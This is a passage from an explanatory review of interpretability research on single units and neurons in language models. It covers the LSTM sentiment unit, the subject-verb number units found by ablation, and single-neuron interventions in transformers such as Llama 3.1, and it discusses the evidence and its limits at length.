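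The paper shows these samples but does not score them, so there is no figure for how often the intervention worked. The positive samples are also less informative than the negative ones because, given the imbalance in the training data, the model would probably have written many favourable reviews without the intervention. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment.

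Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) ran a scored test in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, using another implementation of the same kind of network. They prompted it with a real review and fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 to match that review's sentiment. For each of two websites, they generated 20 reviews from each of 1,000 real ones. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, checked whether the generated reviews kept the original sentiment.

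On Amazon reviews, clamping the unit raised the share of generated reviews with the right sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error. About three in ten generated reviews still had the wrong sentiment with the unit clamped, so the unit influenced the text without determining it.

The test may understate the unit's influence, though. Reading a positive review should already have moved the unit towards its positive value, so clamping it there would change little. Clamping it to the opposite value would have been a harder test.

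### Sentiment in the other 4,095 units

All 4,096 units together did only 0.58 points better than the sentiment unit alone. This small gap shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, but they could still carry the same information. Similarly, if two thermometers hang in the same room, reading the second after the first barely improves an estimate of the temperature, even though the second would have been enough by itself. The gap therefore doesn't support Radford and colleagues' inference that the sentiment unit represents almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

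In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by training classifiers without the sentiment unit. They used the weights Radford and colleagues had released and four collections of reviews. One collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), consists of single sentences from film reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
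|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by less than one point on three of the collections and raised it very slightly on SST. Using only that unit lowered accuracy by about three points on each collection of short texts and by less than one point on the long IMDB reviews, which Radford and colleagues had used for their comparison.

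Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. In another test, they removed units one at a time, starting with those the full classifier gave the highest weights. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit only when about 100 units remained. A few other units did about as well as the sentiment unit when used alone.

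Information about sentiment is therefore highly redundant in this network, but the experiment doesn't show how much the network relies on the unit when writing. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs only after the network had finished reading, then trained a new classifier on the remaining units. The unit was still active during reading and could pass its information to the others. Ablating it in the running network might do more harm, or the other units might compensate.

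Their work also suggests that the network's final memory reflects the most recent sentiment more than the sentiment of the whole text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units in the final memory fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text still scored 89.13%. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

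### From a unit to a direction

Radford and colleagues did not know why so much information about sentiment had ended up in one unit. Knowing whether a review is favourable helps to predict its next words, which explains why the network would learn sentiment but not why it would use a single unit. They suggested that the LSTM's gates may be responsible. The gates multiply each unit's memory separately, which could lead the network to align its concepts with individual units. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a sentiment unit when they trained their own copy of the model, though with the signs for positive and negative reversed, so the result was not specific to one training run.

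Most later language models are transformers, which store information differently. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads weighted sums of these numbers and adds its results to them. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to reserve one position in the list for one concept, so sentiment might lie along a direction that combines many positions.

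Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers. They used sentences such as "I thought this movie was", followed by one of about 30 positive or 30 negative adjectives. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average activations for the negative adjectives from the average for the positive ones. All five methods gave similar directions, none of them concentrated on a few positions.

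To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers paired positive phrases from SST with negative ones. They ran the model on one phrase of each pair while replacing its value along the direction with the value from the other phrase. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, this reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of cases for the most effective direction, 17.4% for the direction from simple averages, and 0.6% for a random one. The most effective direction came from a method that searches for the largest effect on the output, while the averages use only observation. As with the tree units in the church generator, searching by effect can find a stronger effect than observation does, though the effect found by observation is real.

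In a larger Pythia model, ablating the sentiment direction in every layer and at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews that the model had previously classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Ablating random directions changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although a comma expresses no sentiment. The model apparently gathers the sentiment of the preceding words there, similar to how the LSTM's sentiment unit changes at the end of a sentence.

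Individual neurons still contribute to this direction. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Tigges and colleagues compared these lists with the sentiment direction in the smallest GPT-2 and found that some lists match it much more closely than most. Several of the closely matching neurons respond to narrow patterns. One activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". They seem to correct the sentiment in particular phrases, whereas the LSTM's unit kept a running estimate of local sentiment throughout a review. Tigges and colleagues presented these neurons as examples and did not ablate them.

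Later work confirms that such directions also affect the outputs of newer models. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports that removing a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion lowered sentiment accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points in three language models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), small changes along a direction learned from sentiment labels changed the model's answer more than changes along any of 50 random directions.

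### Emotion neurons in transformers

So far, experiments on transformers have found sets of neurons that affect sentiment or emotion, but no single neuron with as broad an influence as the 2017 unit. *LM-Debugger* (2022), for example, describes how to make GPT-2 write positive or negative reviews by switching on a group of neurons that promote words such as "superb" or "terrible". As in 2017, the evidence consists of sample texts.

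A single neuron can sometimes determine how a model classifies a particular input. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), changing neuron 700 in one layer of RoBERTa, a transformer that classifies text, changed the sentiment it assigned to a sentence about a horror podcast. Changing the same neuron together with two others did not, so the effects of neurons evidently do not just add up. This one example does not show that the neuron matters for other sentences.

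Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, searched two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 for neurons selective for six emotions. They measured how often each neuron was active in dialogues expressing each emotion, and selected the 1% whose activity was most concentrated. In the smaller model, the number of neurons selected per emotion ranged from 1,070 for surprise to 1,882 for anger.

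They then set the neurons for one emotion to zero and asked the model to name the emotion in new dialogues. In the smaller model, silencing the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But silencing the happiness neurons hardly changed accuracy on happiness, and silencing the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the larger model, accuracy on surprise fell the most, from 93.17% to 73.83%, while accuracy on disgust hardly changed.

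Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate for some emotions. The way they chose the neurons may also be partly responsible, judging by *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026). Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing neurons for an emotion in three models that take speech as input and produce text. Each time, they silenced 0.5% of the neurons in the part of the model that produces the answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3.

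| Neurons silenced | Emotion they were chosen for | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Most often active for the emotion | −34.62 | −35.30 |
| Activity most concentrated on few emotions (entropy) | −6.49 | −1.88 |
| Activity furthest from the neuron's average over emotions | −15.17 | −1.96 |
| Largest lead of the top emotion over the second | −14.63 | +0.70 |

Silencing random neurons changed accuracy by only −0.13 points. The most active neurons matter for every emotion, so silencing them damages the model in general. The entropy method, essentially the one Lee and colleagues used, changed accuracy on the target emotion even less in the other two models, by +1.04 and −0.81 points. The last two methods worked in all three models, lowering accuracy on the target emotion by about 12 to 15 points and changing accuracy on the other emotions by less than 2 points on average.

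Like the class selectivity index, entropy has the weakness that it doesn't measure how active a neuron is. A neuron that is active for 0.3% of the tokens in angry speech and 0.1% in speech expressing any other emotion has the same entropy as one that is active for 30% and 10%. Anger leads the next emotion by 0.2 percentage points for the first neuron and 20 for the second, so a method based on this lead scores the second much higher.

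Zhao and colleagues also amplified the neurons chosen by the last two methods. This raised accuracy on the target emotion by only about 2 to 3 points, much less than the drop from silencing the same neurons. They multiplied the activations, which has little effect on neurons that are nearly inactive during a recording. Amplifying the neurons for all the emotions at once gave mixed results, possibly because the neurons compete with one another.

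Other researchers have used emotion neurons to control what a model writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, found a direction for each of six emotions in a small Llama model, then ranked neurons by how strongly they push the residual stream along it. Silencing the top two to four neurons in each of the model's 28 layers sharply reduced activity along the direction, and silencing up to 128 per layer reduced it only slightly more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test measures the same quantity they used to choose the neurons.

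Their test on generated text is more convincing. For each emotion, they selected up to about 560 components, made up of neurons and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They adjusted these components while the model answered neutral prompts that did not mention emotion. Another language model judged that 99.65% of the answers expressed the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% when Wang and colleagues instead added the emotion's direction to the residual stream. The largest difference was for surprise, where the success rate rose from 67.71% to 100%.

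The number of neurons involved may depend on the emotion. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examined the second-to-last layer of a multilingual transformer trained to recognize emotions. Many neurons varied moderately for joy, while a few stood out sharply for sadness. The study did not change any neuron's value, so whether the model depends on those few remains untested.

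## Removing single units from recurrent language models

Radford and colleagues fixed the value of the sentiment unit, but they did not remove it to see whether the network needed it. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed the units of another LSTM one at a time. Two of its 1,300 units proved crucial for choosing a singular or plural verb when another noun comes between the verb and its subject.

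### The agreement test

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this agreement to test neural networks. They gave a language model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compared the probabilities it assigned to "are" and "is" as the next word. The model passes if "are" is more probable, and guessing would be right half the time. The word "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will assign "is" the higher probability.

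Attractors are uncommon in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues found that a network shown only the nouns of a sentence could predict the verb's number about 95% of the time. A model can therefore do well on most sentences without tracking the subject properly.

Such failures are even harder to see in perplexity, the usual score for language models, because it averages over all words. A perplexity of 52 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 52 equally likely words. If removing a unit cut the probability of the correct verb to a tenth of its previous value, but only at one word in a thousand, perplexity would rise from 52 to about 52.1.

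Lakretz and colleagues studied an LSTM from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018). It has two layers of 650 units and learned to predict the next word of English Wikipedia articles. Networks of this kind passed the agreement test on 81.0% of difficult English sentences, and on 74.1% after Gulordava and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with randomly chosen ones. The networks evidently don't rely only on which nouns and verbs tend to occur together.

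### Ablating all 1,300 units

Lakretz and colleagues used templates to build 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They repeated the test with each unit held at zero in turn. Accuracy fell unusually far when they removed unit 776 or unit 988. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
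|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
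| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |

Removing unit 776 seriously hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. The harm was greatest when there was an attractor. Removing any other single unit had no comparable effect.

Lakretz and colleagues also tested the network on sentences from real text. Removing the plural unit lowered agreement accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit made little difference. Even a score that measures only agreement can fail to show a unit's role if it averages over many kinds of sentence.

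They did not report perplexity after the ablations, so their experiment doesn't show how much the two units matter for predicting other words. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) provide the nearest evidence in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, a study of the same network. They searched for a few units, and values to hold them at, that would reverse the verb's number while changing other predictions as little as possible. Clamping an average of 3.3 units at every word reversed the choice in 99.3% of cases. The search selected unit 776 in every run and unit 988 in 44% of runs. It also selected units 79 and 498 in every run, although neither had stood out when ablated alone.

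De Cao and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. It averaged 0.075 per word, roughly equivalent to turning an even choice between two words into a 69–31 one. This is modest but not negligible. The sentences came from the same simple templates, so the effect on ordinary text could differ.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, did test this network on ordinary text, but they removed other groups of units rather than the two number units alone. One group was ten units that retain information about earlier words for an especially long time. Averaged over all words, removing these units lowered the probability of the correct next word less than removing ten random units did, but at the last word of a sentence it lowered the probability slightly more.

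### How the network stores the number

Besides the gates for keeping old memory and adding new values, each unit in this LSTM has a third, which sets how much of its memory it outputs. Lakretz and colleagues recorded these gates while the network read their sentences. In "The boy near the cars greets", the singular unit, 988, works roughly as follows:

1. At "boy", the first gate clears the old memory and the second lets in a new, negative value. If the subject is plural, the second gate stays nearly closed and the unit stores little.
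2. During "near the cars", the unit keeps nearly all its memory and adds almost nothing. If the memory is −1, the two fractions are 0.99 and 0.01, and the new value at "cars" is 1, the memory becomes −0.98.
3. Just before the verb, the third gate opens. The unit has negative weights to singular verbs, so its negative output makes "greets" more likely. Its weights to plural verbs have the opposite sign, which makes "greet" less likely.

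The plural unit, 776, does the same for plural subjects. In both units, the second gate doesn't close completely until one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", in which the second noun determines the number.

For this to work, the gates must depend on whether the verb is still to come. To find out how, the researchers trained a linear model to estimate from the network's activity how deeply each word is nested in the structure of its sentence. They then examined the units with the largest weights in that model. One of them, unit 1150, becomes active at the subject and stays active until the subject's verb, even when a clause with its own verb comes in between. Its activity then drops abruptly.

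Unit 1150 has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to the gates that keep old memory are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for connections to those gates, and its weights to the gates that add new values are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units toward keeping their memory and blocking input from new nouns. Its activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, which reverses this effect and allows the number units to store a new subject's number.

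The evidence for this syntax unit's role is weaker than for the number units because it comes mainly from activity and connection weights. Ablating all the units with large weights in the linear model harmed agreement across an intervening noun more than ablating random groups of the same size, though the difference was only marginal for plural subjects with a singular attractor. But when the researchers ablated each of the 1,300 units individually, ablating unit 1150 did not have an unusually large effect, so other units probably help control the gates.

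### Why short-distance agreement survives

Removing either number unit hardly affects "The boy greets", because other units also carry the subject's number. To show this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the number from the rest of the network at the subject, then tested it at later words. They scored it by the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the classifier always reverses them. The score was fairly high for a few words but fell to zero around the attractor, where the classifier gave the number of "cars" instead of "boy". Classifiers trained on either number unit stayed accurate up to the verb.

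Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units whose activity changes to match the grammatical number of each new noun. Ablating these ten, with or without the two number units, harmed agreement in the easy sentences more than ablating random sets of ten did. The paper does not give the size of the drops, but the result for the ten alone suggests that the number units do not fully compensate for their loss.

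Unit 988, the singular unit, can therefore look dispensable or crucial depending on which sentence the researcher tests. After "The boy", both unit 988 and the short-range units indicate a singular verb, so its information is redundant. After "The boy near the cars", the short-range units indicate a plural verb, and unit 988 is the main remaining source of the correct number.

The short-range units may also cause errors. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the number units almost always hold the correct number even when the network predicts the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units sometimes outweigh the number units.

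### Twenty Italian networks

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such units appear reliably. It used an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Italian Wikipedia, and 19 more trained on the same text that differed only in their random starting weights. Each LSTM had 1,300 units.

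They again ablated every unit in turn. They counted a unit as important if accuracy without it was more than three standard deviations below the average for all 1,300 ablations. Most ablations barely change accuracy, so the standard deviation is tiny, and a unit can meet this criterion even if removing it does little damage. In the original Italian network, removing unit 815 lowered accuracy for singular subjects with a plural attractor only from 98% to 95%, but that was 30.1 standard deviations below average. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, accuracy fell from 94% to 75%.

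All 20 networks had at least one important unit for each of these two kinds of sentence. Unlike in English, removing a single unit never brought accuracy down to chance. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone, then removed the top-ranked units together. For plural subjects, removing two units brought average accuracy down to chance, and every network reached chance with fewer than four removed.

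Removing more units lowered accuracy for plural subjects to around 10%, so the networks chose the singular verb about nine times out of ten. They seem to fall back on the singular rather than agree with the nearest noun, which was also singular in these sentences. Agreeing with the nearest noun would have done equal harm to singular subjects with a plural attractor, but accuracy on those stayed higher in all 20 networks. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had found the same default in the English network, even though the plural forms of the tested verbs were over five times as common in its training text. A default like this can make a unit look less important than it is, because the network may still give the right answer after losing the information the unit carried.

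Lakretz and colleagues also tested gender, using sentences such as "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), where the adjective must be masculine to match "ragazzo". Removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy. After they removed three, accuracy was 0.56 for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 0.52 for the reverse, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They found no default for gender like the one for number.

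The networks also stored number in a very consistent way. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit recorded the subject's number and kept it unchanged until the verb, as in English. Seven networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with opposite signs, instead of a unit specialized for one of them. But all 20 had the same design and training text, so their agreement doesn't show that other kinds of network would develop such units.

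Lakretz and colleagues report that their main English findings held for other LSTMs with different starting weights and settings. De Cao and colleagues retrained the English network five times and could reverse the verb's number in 88.7% of cases by changing an average of 4.7 units at the subject. *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) reports that LSTMs trained on an artificial language also came to rely on a few units for agreement.

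If so few units store a subject's number, a network should have trouble keeping track of two subjects at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids…", where the network must retain the number of "girl" until "loves" and the number of "son" until "avoids". When the two subjects differed in number, the original Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually matching it to the outer subject. It did better than chance when the inner subject came directly before its verb, where the short-range units can help. The researchers had predicted this pattern from the ablations, so it is good independent evidence that the network has little spare capacity for long-distance agreement. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed slightly above chance.

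Like Radford and colleagues, Lakretz and colleagues suspect that LSTMs' gates lead them to store such information in single units. Transformers lack these gates. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 0.5% of units most associated with a grammatical phenomenon lowered transformers' accuracy by an average of only 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units.

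## Interventions on neurons in transformer language models

In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, removing one of 1,300 units could reduce verb agreement accuracy to chance. Transformers have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and researchers have usually had to change hundreds or thousands at once to see a large effect. In a few cases, though, changing a single neuron can switch the model from one kind of answer to another, for example from a state's capital to the state itself.

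### Where the neurons sit

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. Both parts add their results to the list of numbers called the residual stream, which is therefore a running sum:

new sum = old sum + attention output + feed-forward output

Each neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total. If the list begins with 0.2 and −0.1 and the activation is 3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the first position and −0.3 to the second. Later layers receive only the total, so a neuron can affect the answer only by changing it.

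Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons. Its running sum has only 4,096 positions. Some researchers study these positions as units, but changing one is a much less selective intervention, because setting a position to zero erases everything that all the earlier layers have added there, while setting a neuron to zero removes only what that neuron would have added.

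Neurons are also more likely than positions to have a meaning of their own. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately before mixing the results, which may lead training to align concepts with individual neurons. Nothing comparable happens to individual positions in an ordinary transformer.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the set of neurons that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Some openings had other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

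Ablating every neuron in turn would take very long, so they estimated the effects:

estimated effect = difference in activation between the two sentences × sensitivity of the output to the neuron

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and each extra unit of activation widens the gap between the verb scores by 0.5. Its estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron with activations of 6 and 1 is more selective, but its estimated effect is 0 if the output is not sensitive to it. The ranking therefore leaves out neurons that respond to number without influencing the verb.

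One backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives the sensitivity of the output to every neuron. This only estimates the effect of changing a neuron, because the sensitivity can change as the neuron's activation changes. Arora and colleagues therefore tested the chosen neurons by intervening on them in the model, using 40 pairs of each kind that they had not used to choose the neurons.

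They ran two tests. In the first, they held every neuron outside the chosen set at its average and measured how much of the gap remained, compared with holding every neuron at its average. If the gap is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every neuron averaged and 4.8 with only the chosen set running normally, the set preserves (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 95% of the effect. In the second, they held the chosen set at its averages and let the other neurons run normally. With about 200 neurons in the set, nearly all of the effect remained in the first test and nearly all of it disappeared in the second.

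Preserving a behaviour while overwriting everything else is the strict kind of sufficiency that Barez and colleagues describe. This is a demanding test for a group of fewer than one in 2,000 neurons. However, the attention parts kept running, so the neurons didn't produce the behaviour alone. The test sentences also followed the same simple templates as those used to choose the neurons.

Sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of positions in the feed-forward output that did equally well. They were about as small as sets of features learned by a separate network, where each feature typically combines many neurons.

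To see what such neurons respond to, Arora and colleagues examined a larger set of 500 for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, the set mostly contained neurons from middle layers that respond to a noun's number. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the set contained neurons from the last layers that are associated with the verb's number. The LSTM also stored the subject's number and used it later, but with far fewer units.

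Llama's neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, and a neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on different kinds of input. One neuron in layer 30 has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The class selectivity index, which is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, doesn't work for such neurons. If a neuron's highest class average is 2 and its average over the other classes is −1, the index is (2 + 1) / (2 − 1) = 3.

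### A single neuron for state capitals

Arora and colleagues also gave a chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large estimated effects. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. They chose both the neurons and the factor for each group by hand, so the experiment shows that these groups can change the answer to one question,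 but not how reliably they do so.

Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron more systematically. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the largest estimated effect in the "say a capital" group and, according to its description, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. In most cases, this scaling could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

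This is good evidence that one neuron can matter a great deal in a large transformer, especially since the experiment never raised the activation beyond twice its usual value. A model that answers "Texas" seems to have identified the right state, so the neuron probably affects the step from the state to its capital. But all 50 questions have the same form, so the neuron may matter less when the model writes about capitals in other ways, or it may also affect answers unrelated to capitals.

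### Arithmetic and the size of the push

The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B also has neurons that seem to help with particular sums. Arora and colleagues gave it all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit of the answer, they found at least one neuron whose estimated effect clearly separated sums ending in that digit from the rest, in some cases almost perfectly. For sums ending in 2, a neuron in layer 28 contributed an estimated 3.67% of the model's output score, and practically nothing for other sums.

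A search through so many neurons might turn up a good match for any grouping of the sums, so Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by other numbers. No neuron did much better than chance for 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal notation. The digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance matches, but each seems to be only one contributor among many. The percentages are estimates rather than results of changing the neurons.

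*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports a stronger effect from changing one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing neuron 13312 in layer 19 makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add, so it would answer 12 to "3 + 4". In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, pushing neuron 347 in layer 25 switches the output from English to Chinese. To choose candidates, Liu ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between contrasting prompts, and then tested whether pushing them changed the output.

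The push has to be the right size. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text breaks down. In Liu's explanation, the push adds a multiple of the neuron's fixed list of numbers to the running sum. The parts of the model that read the running sum first rescale it to a standard size, so only its direction matters to them. Let g be the size of the push divided by the size of the running sum. The alignment between the new sum and the neuron's list is then

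g / √(1 + g²)

This holds when the push and the running sum start out unrelated, as they nearly always do. If the push is a tenth the size of the sum, the alignment is about 0.1, and the later layers receive almost the same input as before. If the push is three times the size of the sum, the alignment is about 0.95. The later layers then receive little except the neuron's list, whatever the prompt was, and the model repeats itself or writes gibberish.

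For switches like these two, the output changed at an alignment of about 0.3, which requires a push about a third the size of the running sum. In the Llama and Qwen models, the text broke down when the push was about 1.4 to 1.7 times the size of the sum. An experimenter who tries only one strength could therefore conclude that a neuron does nothing, or only damages the model, when a different strength would have produced a clean switch.

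Even a third of the running sum is far more than one neuron normally contributes. Liu's experiments therefore show what the operator neuron can make the model do, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it to choose between adding and multiplying. The capital neuron changed answers at activations much closer to its usual ones. Liu also hand-picked the neurons to test a theory about the size of the push, so the results don't show how common such neurons are.

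### Is there a neuron for the output language?

Arora and colleagues searched the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that control the output language and found none that does so alone. They asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "hot" and "big", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons had estimated effects that depended strongly on the language. The most striking was a neuron in the last layer that contributed an estimated 24.13% of the output score on Hindi prompts and nothing on prompts in the other languages.

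This is compatible with Liu's result. The models are different, and switching from English to Chinese is a narrower task than controlling the choice among nine languages. Arora and colleagues' search could also miss a neuron like Liu's. For these prompts, they estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to it. A neuron that is inactive on English prompts gets an estimated effect of zero there, even if activating it would make the model switch to Chinese. On Chinese prompts, the same neuron might be active but redundant, because many other neurons also make Chinese output more likely.

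### Single units in a model trained to be sparse

Single units might be easier to steer if training forced the model to use few of them at a time. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) built transformers in which every layer except the last two passes on only the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 output values and sets the others to zero. The units here are individual positions in each layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. An ordinary transformer doesn't select among these positions.

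Units in the sparse model were more selective than those in the ordinary models that Takahashi and colleagues trained for comparison, where a typical unit's activity was spread over a much wider range of tokens. Unit 894 in the sparse model came to respond to the word "work" in nearly every layer.

Takahashi and colleagues chose units that were most active on tokens with similar meanings and labelled them by hand. They then added a constant to one unit at every token while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". Without the intervention, the model began a story about two brothers. When they raised the "work" unit, it wrote about a power plant, a challenging project and a huge engine. Raising a "history" unit produced a passage about Greeks and Romans, and raising a "science" unit produced a story about scientists.

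These examples suggest that single units can change the topic, but each unit has only one sample and no success rate. The "work" passage also becomes repetitive. A "number" unit produced little except number words and stray punctuation, much like the breakdown Liu describes when a push is too strong.

The sparse design also made the model worse. On a set of easy school science questions, Takahashi and colleagues' largest sparse model scored 32.62%, while the ordinary model of the same width and depth scored 64.06%, though they describe the differences in accuracy as a few points. Results from such a model may not carry over to transformers that perform well.

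### Units that respond to grammatical errors

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) chose sets of units entirely by how they responded to grammar. They used 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In seven language models, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most consistently between the two versions. The units were again positions in the running sum.

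The researchers selected units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. The model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units.

The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. It was 20.91% in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72% in Mistral 7B, but only 0.76% in DeepSeek LLM 7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be about 3.9%. The same selection rule can therefore find units that strongly affect accuracy in one model but barely affect it in another.

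Ablating a large set of units does general damage even when the units are chosen at random, which makes an effect specific to the selected units hard to detect. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated 5% of the units, accuracy fell by 15.17% for the selected units and by 12.72% for random ones.

Replacing the units with an average instead of zero also narrowed the gap, to 7.88% against 5.82%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used one average over all units rather than each unit's own, so a unit could end up far from its usual value. In five of the models, this average was close to zero and made little difference. The extra damage from random units probably comes mainly from the other two models, especially GPT-2 XL, whose averages often differed clearly from zero.

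The selected units responded very consistently. When the researchers repeated the selection on separate halves of the sentences, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the kind of contrast. But ablation did not do the most damage for the contrasts with the most consistent units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues may have missed some important units because they compared the sizes of activations and ignored their signs. A unit with an activation of 3 on grammatical sentences and −3 on ungrammatical ones would separate the two perfectly, but its activations would be the same size on both. The choice of measure also mattered for emotion neurons, where different ways of ranking responses led to very different ablation effects.

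### Language and reasoning in larger models

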